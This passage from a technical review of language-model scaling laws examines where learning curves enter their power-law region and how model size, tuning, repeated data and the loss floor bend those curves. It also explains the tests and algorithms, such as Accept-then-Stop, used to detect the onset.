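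The bounded formula was slightly less accurate than the best alternative on the digits with the most data, and much less accurate on the TinyStories runs with the most computing. On those TinyStories runs, its typical error was 0.183 on the logarithmic scale, or about 20%, while the best alternative's was 0.079, or about 8%. That alternative has no ceiling and gives each repeat of the text less weight than fresh text. On the TinyStories runs with the most data, the bounded formula had the lowest error, 0.056 against 0.062 for the next best, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped widely.

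Bryant and Liu also tested their formula without the ceiling. In their own experiments, this usually hurt less than removing the term for too little distinct text, so the formula's wins are not mainly evidence for the ceiling. On three of the five published sets, the ceiling made almost no difference. It helped most on the results from *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, where removing it raised the error on the largest datasets from 0.033 to 0.115. That set includes runs on as few as 5 million tokens, the fewest in any of the five sets, so a ceiling might be expected to matter there. But the fitted floor for the same set was zero, which is impossible for real text, so the constants may not measure what their names suggest.

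The older bounded formulas did poorly in this comparison partly because Bryant and Liu fitted them to one variable at a time. A curve that depends only on D cannot describe runs that also differ in model size and training length. This problem would largely disappear on a learning curve made from the best model at each dataset size.

### A calculation for TinyStories

The TinyStories fit can be used to estimate where the power law begins for a model trained from scratch. Bryant and Liu trained transformers with 344,000 to 28.8 million parameters on six dataset sizes from 10,000 to 500 million tokens. Their vocabulary had 2,000 tokens, so L0 is 7.60 nats, and the fitted floor is 0.873. At 2.19 million distinct tokens, the data term is about 0.112, and it falls with an exponent of 0.48:

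h = 0.112 × (2.19 million/D)^0.48

The calculation below leaves out the other two terms, so it describes an ideal model that is large enough and trains for long enough at every dataset size. None of the figures are measured losses.

The loss is halfway between its floor and ceiling when h = 1, at about 23,000 tokens. The slope of the excess loss is 0.48/(1 + h), which reaches 90% of its final value when h = 1/9, at about 2.2 million tokens.

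| Distinct tokens | Loss (nats per token) | Slope of the excess loss, as a share of 0.48 | Slope of the whole loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.90 | 40% | 0.16 |
| 100,000 | 3.09 | 67% | 0.23 |
| 1 million | 1.82 | 86% | 0.21 |
| 10 million | 1.22 | 95% | 0.13 |
| 100 million | 0.99 | 98% | 0.06 |

The slope of the excess rises steadily towards 0.48, but the slope of the whole loss peaks at about 0.24, near 220,000 tokens, and then falls. The ceiling and the floor bend the curve in opposite directions, and around the peak the two bends nearly cancel, so the curve looks straight there even though neither the excess nor the whole loss follows a power law.

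A straight line with a slope of about 0.215 passes within 4% of every point in the first three rows, so a forecaster who measured only those rows could be badly misled. Extending the line to 100 million tokens would give a loss of 0.68 nats, well below the floor. Adding a floor to the power law would not help, because the curve can only become flatter as the dataset grows, while these points become slightly steeper before they flatten. The fit would tend to move the floor towards zero and give much the same straight line.

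The figure of 2.2 million tokens depends on several choices, including the arbitrary threshold of 90%. An 80% threshold would put the onset at about 410,000 tokens, and a 95% threshold would put it at about 11 million. The published uncertainty in the size of the data term matters less, moving the 90% point only between about 1.6 million and 2.8 million tokens.

The shape of the transition matters much more, and the TinyStories results barely constrain it. Bryant and Liu tried replacing h/(1 + h) with 1 − e^(−h), which has the same ceiling but approaches it faster. This fitted the full set of TinyStories runs slightly better, with an error of 0.075 against 0.076. With the same data term, it would put the 90% point at about 600,000 tokens, though refitting would change the constants somewhat. The version with no ceiling, which has no small-data region, had an error of 0.077. Even the smallest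 dataset, at 10,000 tokens, had a calculated loss of 4.9 nats, far below the ceiling of 7.6, so the measurements don't cover the flat part of the curve.

The experiment was also coarse for this purpose. The dataset sizes were mostly ten times apart, so only two or three points fall in the transition, and each came from a single random seed. The learning rate and weight decay were the same throughout, although small datasets usually need their own settings. A typical error of 0.076 means the fitted losses were off by about 8%, nearly as much as the loss falls when the dataset grows from 10 million to 20 million tokens.

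TinyStories consists of simple, synthetic stories that a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens covers easily. Ordinary text has far more rare words and facts, so its exponent is probably smaller and its transition could be longer. A model of news or web pages may therefore need considerably more than 2.2 million tokens to reach the power-law region, but this fit cannot show how many more.

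## How model size, tuning and repeated data bend the curve

A learning curve can bend away from its straight line even when the dataset is well above the onset size. The model may be too small for the text, its settings may suit some subsets better than others, or the number of training passes may be wrong for some subsets. The curve also flattens near its floor, whatever the experimenter does. Several of these bends look alike, and attributing them all to too little text will put the power-law region in the wrong place.

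### When the model is too small

The translation experiment of Hestness and colleagues, mentioned earlier, shows the effect of model size most clearly. The models translated German into English, and the full training set had 4.5 million sequences, with about 130 million tokens in each language. The error was the share of tokens that a model got wrong. For a model of fixed size, it followed

error = aD^(−b) + c

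where c is the error that remains once the model has run out of capacity. The exponent b was 0.36 for the model with 17 million parameters and 0.30 for the one with 48 million. The typical error of the fit was below 0.6%.

The composite curve stayed straight for longer, with an exponent of only 0.128 for the whole error.

A rough calculation shows that capacity already limits a model at the dataset size that suits it best. If model sizes were closely spaced, the composite curve would touch each fixed curve at that dataset size, and the two would have the same slope there. The slope of a fixed curve is b times the share of its error that lies above c. For the 17-million-parameter model, a slope of 0.128 therefore means that only 0.128/0.36, or 36%, of the error lies above c. More text could not remove the other 64%.

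In speech recognition, the same team found that a model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. A model with 87 million parameters stayed close to the trend for the best model size at each amount of data for much longer.

For text, Kaplan and colleagues combined model size and dataset size in one formula:

L = [(N_c/N)^0.74 + D_c/D]^0.103

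N is the number of parameters outside the vocabulary tables, and the fitted constants are N_c = 6.4 × 10^13 and D_c = 1.8 × 10^13. For a model of fixed size, the slope on log-log axes is then

0.103/(1 + D/D_N), where D_N = D_c(N/N_c)^0.74

The slope falls to half its full value when D equals D_N, which is about 170 million tokens for a 10-million-parameter model and 5.1 billion for a 1-billion-parameter model. It is a tenth below its full value when D is one-ninth of D_N. By this formula, the 10-million-parameter model's curve would start to bend at around 19 million tokens, close to the smallest dataset in the study, so an experimenter using that model might never see a straight section.

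### When the settings suit only some subsets

The word and character models of Hestness and colleagues drifted above the trend at 10% and 2% of the corpus. Limited capacity or an approaching error floor could have caused this, but larger batches and learning rates closed much of the gap, so at least that part came from poor tuning. The team recommended checking the data, the model and its training for faults whenever results depart from the line.

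Small subsets often need smaller batches, because a model updates its parameters once per batch and large batches leave few updates in each pass over the data. Kaplan and colleagues used batches of about 524,000 tokens for most of their runs. On their smallest subset, of about 22 million tokens, the model got only 40 updates per pass. Their formula failed to fit this subset, and they suggested that such a tiny dataset might belong to a different regime. The batch size could be part of the explanation.

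Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained 3,700 language models to find how the best settings change. The best batch size, in tokens, was

0.58 × D^0.571

so it grew by about half with each doubling of the training text. For 22 million tokens, the formula gives a batch of about 9,000, or one-58th of the batch that Kaplan and colleagues used. That is a long extrapolation, since Li and colleagues fitted the formula to runs on at least 2 billion tokens. There is also disagreement about the rule itself. *Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning via Trajectory Invariance Principle* (2025) disputes that the best batch size grows with the dataset, and reports that the best learning rate hardly changes while the best weight decay falls. An experimenter can't safely take the settings for a small subset from either source.

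The search for good settings may have to be much larger than usual. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters, trained on varying amounts of text. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each scale, they could not detect the law. With 64 they could detect it, but its forecasts were weak, and with 256 its forecasts were accurate.

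Small models were the hardest to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would therefore include at least one such setting about 28% of the time for the smaller model and 73% of the time for the larger. If every scale gets the same number of tries, the smaller scales end up with losses further above their best, which makes the curve look too steep. The amount of text also affects the difficulty. Increasing either model size or the amount of text changed the sensitivity to settings only slightly when the other was small, but removed most of it when the other was large.

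Using the same settings for every model size can also distort the fit. In *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope* (2022), which covers fine-tuning of models of different sizes, small models performed well below their best with settings chosen for large ones. This made the fitted slope too steep, so forecasts for larger models overestimated their performance. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling-law research, tested a single learning rate for all models and found that the fitted law changed dramatically depending on the rate.

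A poor result at just one size is easier to recognise because it makes the local slope drop and then overshoot, which a real change of region would not normally do. For example, if the true exponent is 0.066 and the loss on one subset is 5% too high, the local slope leading up to that subset falls to about zero and the next one rises to about 0.14.

### When the model is too large

Kaplan and colleagues also asked how much text a model needs to avoid overfitting. They compared its loss on D tokens with its loss on practically unlimited text, and counted the percentage difference as overfitting. Repeated runs with different random seeds varied by about 0.02, so they looked for the dataset size at which overfitting would be no larger than that. The answer was

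D ≳ 5,000 × N^0.74

A model with a billion parameters needs about 23 billion tokens. The amount of text needed grows as N^0.74, where N is the number of parameters, so a model ten times as large needs only about 5.5 times as much text.

A model that meets this condition has little left to gain from more text, so the condition should not be read as the amount of text needed to reach the power-law region. The next table compares the condition with the slopes implied by the formula for model size and dataset size.

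| Parameters | Slope falls to 90% of full value | Slope falls to half | Overfitting condition met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 19 million tokens | 170 million | 760 million |
| 100 million | 100 million | 940 million | 4.2 billion |
| 1 billion | 570 million | 5.1 billion | 23 billion |

By the time a model meets the condition, the slope of its learning curve has fallen to about 18% of the full value. A learning curve for one fixed model should therefore stay well below the sizes in the last column.

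The condition does not set the largest useful model size either. For a dataset of 200 million tokens, it gives a model of about 1.7 million parameters, but by tuning weight decay, Kim and colleagues kept lowering the loss on that much text as they increased the model size to 1.4 billion parameters. Kaplan and colleagues stressed that they had not tuned regularisation (methods that limit memorising, such as dropout and weight decay) as they varied the model and the dataset.

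Without that tuning, an oversized model can do worse than a smaller one. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained models on 100 million tokens for one pass. Models with more than 2 billion parameters had clearly higher losses than those with 200 million to 1 billion. The researchers suspected too little regularisation. They tried a method for carrying settings over to larger models, but it does not cover regularisation, and it raised the losses further.

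Using one large model for every subset makes this problem worst on the smallest ones, and the left side of the curve becomes too steep. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the damage from repeated text by about 70%, but raised the loss of models that made only one pass through the text. The best value therefore depends on how scarce the text is, so using the same value for every subset favours one end of the curve.

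### When the number of passes is wrong

Training on a small subset usually takes several passes, which can be mistaken for extra data. Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models to measure how much a repeated token is worth. When they trained an 8.7-billion-parameter model for four passes over 44 billion tokens, its loss was only 0.5% higher than when they trained it for one pass over 178 billion.

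They described the results with an effective dataset size, the amount of fresh text that would be worth as much as the repeated text:

D_eff = D × [1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))]

D is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and the fitted constant R* is about 15.4. Four passes are worth 3.7 times the distinct text, and 16 passes are worth 10.6 times. The total never exceeds 16.4 times the distinct text, however many passes there are.

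If every subset gets the same number of passes, D_eff is a fixed multiple of D, so the curve shifts but keeps its slope. The slope changes when every run has the same total length, as when an experimenter fixes the number of training steps. The next table applies the formula to runs of a billion tokens each.

| Distinct tokens | Passes | Effective tokens | Slope to the next row, as a share of the true slope |
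|---|---|---|---|
| 15.6 million | 64 | 252 million | 70% |
| 62.5 million | 16 | 662 million | 25% |
| 250 million | 4 | 931 million | 5% |
| 1 billion | 1 | 1 billion | — |

The slopes describe excess loss, which is the loss above what would remain with unlimited data. Going from 250 million to a billion distinct tokens seems to lower the loss by almost nothing, because repeating the smaller subset makes up the difference. This looks like a floor on a graph, but training longer on the larger subset would lower its loss and remove much of the bend.

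Later work has corrected the formula in several ways. It allows the value of a repeat to fall to zero but no further, whereas real models can get worse. Muennighoff and colleagues knew this and left most such runs out of the fit, arguing that an experimenter can simply stop training. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* keeps them in. It treats each repeated token as fresh but adds a penalty to the loss, which in its simplest form is

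P × R × N/D

where P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with every extra pass and with the number of parameters per distinct token. (Bryant and Liu's bounded law has a term for too little distinct text that also grows with model size.) On the multi-pass runs in that study, the penalty explained 95% of the variation in loss and the effective-data formula 58%. For a model with 250 million parameters that made eight passes over 200 million tokens, a more detailed version of the penalty came to about 0.135 nats.

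The same work reversed Muennighoff and colleagues' advice to spend extra computing on more passes over the data before spending it on larger models. The basic constants in their law came from a fit to Hoffmann and colleagues' results and explained only 71% of the variation among Muennighoff and colleagues' own single-pass runs. Refitting the constants to those runs raised the figure to 99%, and the revised law favoured larger models with fewer passes.

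Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, directly measured the value of repeated tokens by finding how much fresh text would give the same loss. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after four or five passes when the model trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, counting repeats, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. A single constant such as 15.4 therefore can't hold for every model and dataset. About a quarter of the runs with repeated data ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text.

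With a billion distinct tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to about four for one with 2 billion. Chai and Xiong summarise these results as

best passes ≈ 4.5 × (D/N)^0.51

If the formula also holds for a fixed model as the dataset size changes, a subset a quarter as large needs about half as many passes. Giving every subset the same number of passes would then overtrain the small ones or undertrain the large ones.

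The numbers do not carry over between training methods. Yang and colleagues' 85-million-parameter model did best after 9 to 14 passes on its ten subsets, while this formula would give 1.5 to 5. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay or dropout, which probably made their models overfit sooner. The order of the text also matters. Repeating each portion several times in a row, instead of going through the whole dataset on each pass, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte.

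### When the loss approaches the floor

The irreducible loss bends the curve even if every model is large enough and perfectly tuned. To see by how much, start from the power law with a floor:

L = E + BD^(−β)

Differentiating L with respect to ln D gives −βBD^(−β), which is −β(L − E). Dividing by L gives the slope on log-log axes. Without its minus sign, this is the formula given earlier:

apparent slope = β(L − E)/L

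The apparent slope is the true exponent, β, multiplied by the share of the loss above the floor. It is β/2 when the loss is twice the floor and β/11 when the loss is 10% above the floor.

A model of limited size has a higher floor, E + A/N^α, which replaces E in the same formula. The next table uses the single-pass fit from *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, in which E = 1.84, A = 217, α = 0.30, B = 4,964 and β = 0.427. The floor is 3.15 nats for the smallest model in the table and 2.27 for the billion-parameter model.

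| Training tokens | Apparent slope, 25 million parameters | Apparent slope, 1 billion parameters | Apparent slope, unlimited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 400 million | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 1.6 billion | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 6.4 billion | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The exponent stays at 0.427, but the slope for the unlimited model falls by more than two-thirds over six doublings. The curve for a fixed model flattens sooner but has much the same shape. We therefore cannot tell from a single curve how much of the flattening is due to the floor of the language and how much to the limits of the model, and a floor fitted to that curve will combine the two.

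The fitted floor also depends on the range the fitting procedure allows. When *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fitted loss against computing power, changing the upper limit on the floor moved the exponent from 0.048 to 0.074 on the same data.

### Telling the causes apart

A model that is too small, too little training on the large subsets, and the loss floor all flatten the right-hand side of the curve, and poor tuning can too. The floor is the hardest of these to establish, because no single run can rule out that a better model would reach a lower loss. It becomes the likely explanation only after larger models, more passes over the data and a wider hyperparameter search have failed to straighten the curve.

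| Cause | Visible sign | Experiment that would distinguish it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited capacity | The curve flattens on the right, and does so earlier for smaller models | Train a model several times larger on the largest subsets, with its settings retuned. The loss should return towards the line |
| Poor tuning | One subset has too high a loss, so the slope drops and then overshoots, or the losses drift at one end | Keep the model size fixed and search many more batch sizes and learning rates on the suspect subsets and their neighbours |
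| Overfitting by an oversized model | The smallest subsets have losses that are too high, and larger models do worse on them | Increase weight decay on those subsets, and separately try smaller models. Either should lower the loss |
| Wrong number of passes | Loss on unseen text is still falling when training on the large subsets ends, or starts rising long before training on the small ones ends | Tune the number of passes for each subset, with a learning-rate schedule that ends with the run |
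| Irreducible loss | The slope falls gradually on the right, even for the best models | Repeat the largest subsets with larger models, more passes and more settings. The flattening should remain, and the excess over one fitted floor should stay straight when more text is added |

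## How to test whether a dataset size is in the power-law region

Hestness and colleagues proposed comparing model designs on small samples and scaling up only the best ones, but they had no method for choosing a sample that was "large enough". The sample has to be in the power-law region for every design. A poor loss does not by itself show that the sample is too small, because a badly tuned model can do no better than guessing even with ample text.

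Fine-tuning losses published by Lin and colleagues show that a comparison on too little data can favour the wrong model. After training on 12,800 examples of mixed instructions, Cerebras-GPT-256M had a loss of 2.90 and LaMini-GPT-124M had 3.42, but both curves were still getting steeper. They crossed between 102,400 and 204,800 examples, and at 1.6 million LaMini-GPT-124M had the lower loss, 1.74 against 1.88. Viering and Loog describe the same problem with older methods. In a comparison of logistic regression with decision trees, the curves crossed on 15 of 36 datasets, with logistic regression better on small samples.

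### Five tests

No single measurement shows that a dataset size is in the power-law region, but five tests together rule out most of the alternatives.

The first check is whether the loss is well below what a model could achieve from word frequencies alone. For a 10,000-word vocabulary, that baseline is about 6.6 nats if frequencies follow Zipf's law, though counting the words in the actual corpus gives a better figure. A loss near the baseline can mean too little text or bad settings. If a wider search finds a setting that gets far below the baseline, there was enough text for that much learning. Passing this test is only weak evidence that the dataset is in the power-law region, because a model can beat word frequencies long before the slope of its learning curve settles, as in the TinyStories calculation.

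In the power-law region, the local slopes should agree over several doublings of the dataset size, allowing for noise and for the slow decline that a floor causes. Two agreeing slopes are weak evidence because noise can easily produce them. Even a longer run of equal slopes can be a coincidence, because the bends from the ceiling and the floor nearly cancel along one stretch of the curve.

Residuals test the curve using all the measurements at once, whereas a slope uses only two. They are the differences between the logarithm of each measured loss and a straight line fitted to the logarithms of loss and dataset size. If the curve is flattening, the residuals will be positive at both ends and negative in the middle. If it is getting steeper, they will be negative at both ends and positive in the middle. A floor in the loss can explain flattening but never steepening, as *Cliff-Learning* (2023)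 proves. Steepening therefore suggests that the smallest subsets are in the small-data region, or that the models trained on the middle subsets are badly tuned. This test needs more than a handful of points, since three or four residuals often form a pattern by chance.

*Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026), from a European project to build open language models, shows how patterns in the residuals can reveal a wrong formula. The usual formula adds separate terms for model size and dataset size. Its residuals rose with the amount of text for small models and fell for large ones, so the two effects were not separate. A formula that coupled the two effects cut the typical error on a held-out model with 1.7 billion parameters by two-thirds.

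A harder test than checking the fit is to leave out the largest one or two subsets, fit the curve to the rest, and see whether it predicts the missing losses to within the noise. This test is limited because many different curves agree close to the data. Lourie and colleagues compared independent fits, each based on 128 runs, which agreed well near the measurements but gave very different floors. A successful prediction two doublings away is good evidence that the curve holds over those two doublings, but weak evidence that it holds further out.

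Finally, the slope should stay the same after a wider search for settings and with a larger model. Checking this guards against the false bends described earlier, but no search is exhaustive. Lourie and colleagues show that when random search gets close to the best settings, the lowest losses follow a distribution they call a noisy quadratic. This provides a partial check, because if the losses don't follow that distribution, the search has probably not reached the best settings. They also show that an error at either end of the range changes the fitted line more than an error in the middle, so the smallest and largest subsets most need careful tuning.

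### How noise limits the slope

Suppose the loss is near 4 nats and has a standard deviation of 0.02 across random seeds, the figure used to derive the overfitting rule described earlier. The error in the logarithm of each loss is then 0.02/4, or 0.005. The local slope is the difference between two such logarithms divided by ln 2, so its error is √2 × 0.005/ln 2, or 0.010. If the true exponent is 0.066, about a third of measured slopes would fall outside 0.056 to 0.076.

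Across k doublings, the error is k times smaller:

error in slope ≈ √2 × σ/(k × L × ln 2)

where σ is the standard deviation of the loss. Three doublings bring the error down to 0.003 and six to 0.0017. Fitting a line through all seven points of a six-doubling series lowers it slightly further, to 0.0014. Averaging four runs at each size halves all these figures.

Finding the onset is harder than measuring a slope, because the experimenter has to show that the slope has stopped changing. The loss at the middle of three sizes affects the two neighbouring slopes in opposite directions, so the error in their difference is √6 × 0.005/ln 2, or 0.018. A real increase in slope from 0.040 to 0.066 would be only one and a half times that error. Comparing the average slope over three doublings with the average over the next three reduces the error to 0.006, which would make the same increase clear.

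The estimate of 0.02 nats for noise is too high for some experiments and too low for others. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on three separate samples of a billion tokens, and the standard deviation of the loss was only 0.0002 to 0.003 nats. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), which tests a change to the transformer on models of 58 million and 134 million parameters, the standard deviation was at most 0.016 nats. But repeating text can increase the noise. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) trained an 80-million-parameter model from five different starting points. On a test set of books, the standard deviation rounded to zero when the model saw its text once, and was 0.06 nats when the text was repeated 32 times. At that model's loss of 5.59, an error of 0.06 nats would make a one-doubling slope uncertain by 0.022. Small subsets usually need many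 passes, so the noise may be largest on the left of the curve, where the power-law region begins.

Repeating a run with a new seed also misses any error that comes from the settings, so error bars based on seeds alone are too narrow. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, changing the batch size moved the loss from 2.98 to 3.04, about 20 times the largest variation between samples. Lin and colleagues' fine-tuning results for GPT-2 also look less smooth than the variation between seeds would suggest. Repeated runs on small subsets of the instruction data differed by only 0.001 to 0.002 nats, which would move a slope by less than 0.001, yet successive slopes from 1,600 to 12,800 examples were 0.062, 0.024 and 0.110. The most likely cause is the search for settings, which covered only four learning rates and three batch sizes.

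### The Accept-then-Stop algorithm

Lin and colleagues built an automatic version of the straight-line test. They wanted to choose the best of 30 models to fine-tune when they could afford to train each one on only a small part of the data. Their algorithm, "Accept then Stop", starts with the largest affordable subset and works down:

1. Fine-tune the model on the largest subset and record the logarithms of the subset's size and the loss.
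2. Halve the subset and fine-tune again, until there are three points. Accept these without a test.
3. Fit a straight line to the accepted points, halve the subset once more, and fine-tune the model on it.
4. Measure how far the new point is from the line, using the score below. If the score is 5 or less, accept the point and return to step 3. If it is more than 5, discard the point and stop.
5. Extend the line through the accepted points to the full dataset and read off the predicted loss.

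The score is

I = |ln L − f(ln D)|/σ

where f is the fitted line and σ is the standard deviation of the accepted points around it. A large score is meant to show that the new subset is in the small-data region. As in any doubling series, all the subsets together take less than twice as much computing as the largest alone.

The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual losses across the 30 models. The figures in brackets are for a simpler method that ranks the models by their loss on the largest subset within the budget.

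| Share of data available | Mixed instructions | Translation | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.91 (0.61) | 0.99 (0.94) | 0.99 (0.93) |
| 1/64 | 0.61 (0.29) | 0.86 (0.65) | 0.92 (0.81) |
| 1/512 | 0.46 (0.16) | 0.62 (0.35) | 0.91 (0.65) |

Lin and colleagues also scored each choice of model from 0% for the worst to 100% for the best. Accept then Stop averaged 92% on instructions, 99% on translation and 95% on summaries. The simpler method averaged 60% to 93% on instructions, depending on the share of data used, but did as well as Accept then Stop on translation, so better predictions do not always lead to a better choice.

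The straight line also did better than Lin and colleagues' own curved law. With 1/512 of the data, the average correlation was 0.66 for the line and 0.59 for the curved law, which has four constants to estimate from very few points. But the algorithm did worse when every subset it could use was in the small-data region, because it then fits its line to the wrong part of the curve and has no larger subsets with which to detect the mistake.

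The algorithm is less suited to finding the onset than to choosing a model, because its result can depend on how one calculates σ. On the published losses for GPT-2 on mixed instructions, it starts from 204,800 examples, accepts the subsets down to 25,600 and rejects 12,800, where the loss is about 2% below the line. The line predicts a loss of 1.83 at 1.6 million examples, close to the measured 1.79. Dividing the squared residuals by the number of points gives a score of 5.7 for the rejected subset, but the usual correction for having fitted a line gives 4.0, and the algorithm would then accept 12,800 too.

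When the algorithm starts from 1.6 million examples, the first three points happen to lie almost exactly on a line, so σ is only 0.0009. The next subset, 204,800, misses the line by 1% and scores 10.7, so the algorithm stops at once. Its loss is above the line, so the curve is steeper there than among the larger subsets. A point in the small-data region should be below the line, because the curve flattens on the left. The score is the same whether a point is above or below the line, so the algorithm treats a slight bend or a tuning error as the start of the small-data region.

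Anyone using the algorithm to find an onset should therefore check the direction of each miss and estimate σ from repeated and retuned runs instead of from three residuals. *LENSLLM* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the halving and the stopping test but divides by the square root of σ. This would reduce the score of 10.7 to 0.3, so a chance alignment of the first three points would matter much less. The paper's theory of the two phases is less convincing. It bounds the error by a term that falls quickly for small samples and another that falls more slowly for large ones, but a curve with that shape would be steepest at the start, where the measured curves are flattest.

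### A worked diagnosis

The next table shows invented losses for word models with a 10,000-word vocabulary, trained on nine subsets covering eight doublings in size. Each loss is the average of four runs and has a standard error of 0.01 nats, so each slope has an error of about 0.004.

| Words | First loss | Slope from previous size | Loss after checks | Revised slope | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
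| 1 million | 5.98 | — | 5.98 | — | Small-data region |
| 2 million | 5.90 | 0.019 | 5.90 | 0.019 | Small-data region |
| 4 million | 5.74 | 0.040 | 5.74 | 0.040 | Doubtful |
| 8 million | 5.50 | 0.062 | 5.50 | 0.062 | Power-law region |
| 16 million | 5.25 | 0.067 | 5.25 | 0.067 | Power-law region |
| 32 million | 4.99 | 0.073 | 4.99 | 0.073 | Power-law region |
| 64 million | 4.87 | 0.035 | 4.76 | 0.068 | Power-law region, once retuned |
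| 128 million | 4.53 | 0.104 | 4.53 | 0.071 | Power-law region |
| 256 million | 4.41 | 0.039 | 4.33 | 0.065 | Power-law region, with a larger model |

Every subset's loss is below the word-frequency baseline of about 6.6 nats, so the baseline rules none of them out. The slopes are more informative. They rise from 0.019 to about 0.07, drop at 64 million words, rise above that level at 128 million and drop again at 256 million.

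A drop followed by an overshoot suggests one bad point, so the team searches more settings at 64 million words, and the loss falls to 4.76. The same search at 256 million words doesn't lower the loss. A larger model lowers it to 4.33 but does no better than the original model at 128 million words, which suggests the original was too small only for the largest subset.

The six subsets from 8 million words upwards now fit a straight line with an exponent of 0.069. Every loss is within 0.008 nats of the line, and the deviations form no clear pattern. A line fitted only to the subsets from 8 million to 64 million words predicts a loss of 4.32 at 256 million words, and the measured loss is 4.33.

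To find the onset, the team extends the six-point line to smaller datasets. The losses at 1 million and 2 million words are 0.38 and 0.16 nats below the line, far more than noise could explain. Poor tuning cannot explain these gaps either, because better settings would lower the losses and widen the gaps. At 4 million words, the loss is only 0.03 nats below the line, about twice the expected error. The team should report an onset of about 8 million words, note that it could be nearer 4 million, and run more repeats at 4 million if the difference matters.

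### Why a straight line is not proof

A power law with a floor of 2 nats and an exponent of 0.118 also passes within 0.02 nats of all six points on the invented line, so the points do not show that the loss follows a pure power law. At 262 billion words, a thousand times the size of the largest subset, the pure power law predicts a loss of 2.67 nats and the version with a floor predicts 3.03 nats.

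Training on a larger dataset would distinguish these two formulas sooner than repeating runs at the existing sizes. At 512 million words, their predictions differ by 0.03 nats, about twice the likely error. At 1,024 million words, the predictions are 3.93 and 3.98 nats, a difference the team could detect at the same level of noise. Floors between 0 and 2 nats would take longer to rule out.

A bend beyond the measured dataset sizes, which the broken power law of Caballero and colleagues allows, is harder to exclude. A nearly straight segment between two bends can pass the slope and residual tests and correctly predict held-out losses up to the next bend. Measurements within the segment may show a gradual bend as curvature, but they cannot rule out a sharp one further on.

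To compare the candidates, fit each formula to the same losses and penalise it for its extra constants. A broken power law needs measurements on both sides of its bend, so the comparison should include the small subsets that a pure power law leaves out. *Model selection for identifying power-law scaling* (2015) points out that anyone who simply fits a straight line on log-log axes has already assumed a power law. It recommends comparing the line with curved alternatives using the corrected Akaike information criterion (AICc) or the Bayesian information criterion, both of which reward a close fit and charge for each constant. For least-squares fits,

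AICc = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

where n is the number of points, RSS is the sum of squared residuals, and k is the number of constants, including one for the noise. The formula with the lowest value wins.

If this criterion favours the pure power law for a short series, that is very weak evidence against a floor. With six points, adding a floor raises the penalty from 18 to 48, so the criterion favours the model with a floor only if it cuts the sum of squared residuals by a factor of about 150. With 11 points, a factor of 1.6 is enough.

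Few studies of text models have compared power laws with other formulas. In their 2021 review, Viering and Loog criticised several influential papers, including the one by Hestness and colleagues, for testing no alternatives and reporting no statistical measure of fit. They concluded that a power law was only "a good candidate learning curve model". They also listed 14 formulas that researchers had tried. In one study of decision trees on 121 datasets, an exponential fitted best far more often than a power law, but the study judged the formulas only on the points used to fit them, and decision trees are a poor guide to neural networks. Barkeshli and colleagues have since compared power laws with exponentials for transformers, but a single exponential is easy to outperform. *(Mis)Fitting* reports that researchers often choose a formula based on intuition, earlier work or the data they happen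 to have.

The choice of formula affects the estimated loss floor as well as the forecast. In the OpenEuroLLM experiments, two formulas were fitted to the same losses. The one with separate terms gave a floor of 1.42 nats, and the one with coupled terms gave 1.03 nats.

### Comparing designs on small samples

Each design has its own onset size, so a sample can be large enough for one and too small for another. A fair comparison needs a short learning curve for each design, tuned separately, with at least two or three sizes that pass the tests. If the gap between the curves is steady across those sizes, the better design is likely to stay ahead for the next few doublings of the dataset, but if the gap is shrinking, the curves may cross.

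Pairing runs by random seed makes small gaps in loss easier to measure. *LayerRoPE* trained every design with the same three seeds, which set both the starting values and the order of the text. Comparing the designs seed by seed removes random variation that affects them all equally. The new design had the lowest loss with every seed at both model sizes.

Loss is a better measure for these comparisons than scores on question-answering benchmarks. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens with eight different seeds, and most benchmark scores varied widely, even when the seed changed only the starting values and not the order of the text. Loss was relatively stable, although the paper cautions that loss alone is an unreliable guide to what a model can do. Lourie and colleagues, however, compared two designs trained on the same text and found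 that models with equal losses had similar scores on several tasks. Those designs were closely related, so the result may not hold for very different ones.

Lourie and colleagues' experiment is also a good test of the original proposal. They tested whether a transformer's normalisation layers, which keep its internal numbers in a stable range, work better before or after each main processing step, a question that took the field nearly three years to settle. They trained hundreds of models with 4 million and 34 million parameters, increased the amount of text along with model size, and checked the fitted laws on models with 134 million parameters. The experiment used about as much computing as a handful of billion-parameter training runs.

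Placing the layers first gave lower losses over the sizes tested and was easier to tune, which agrees with current practice. The forecast for much larger models depended on the loss floor. Placing the layers afterwards eventually gave lower losses if each design had its own floor, but placing them first stayed ahead if both shared one. Lourie and colleagues trusted the comparison near the measured sizes and did not use the extrapolated lines to choose the better design.

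## How many words are needed

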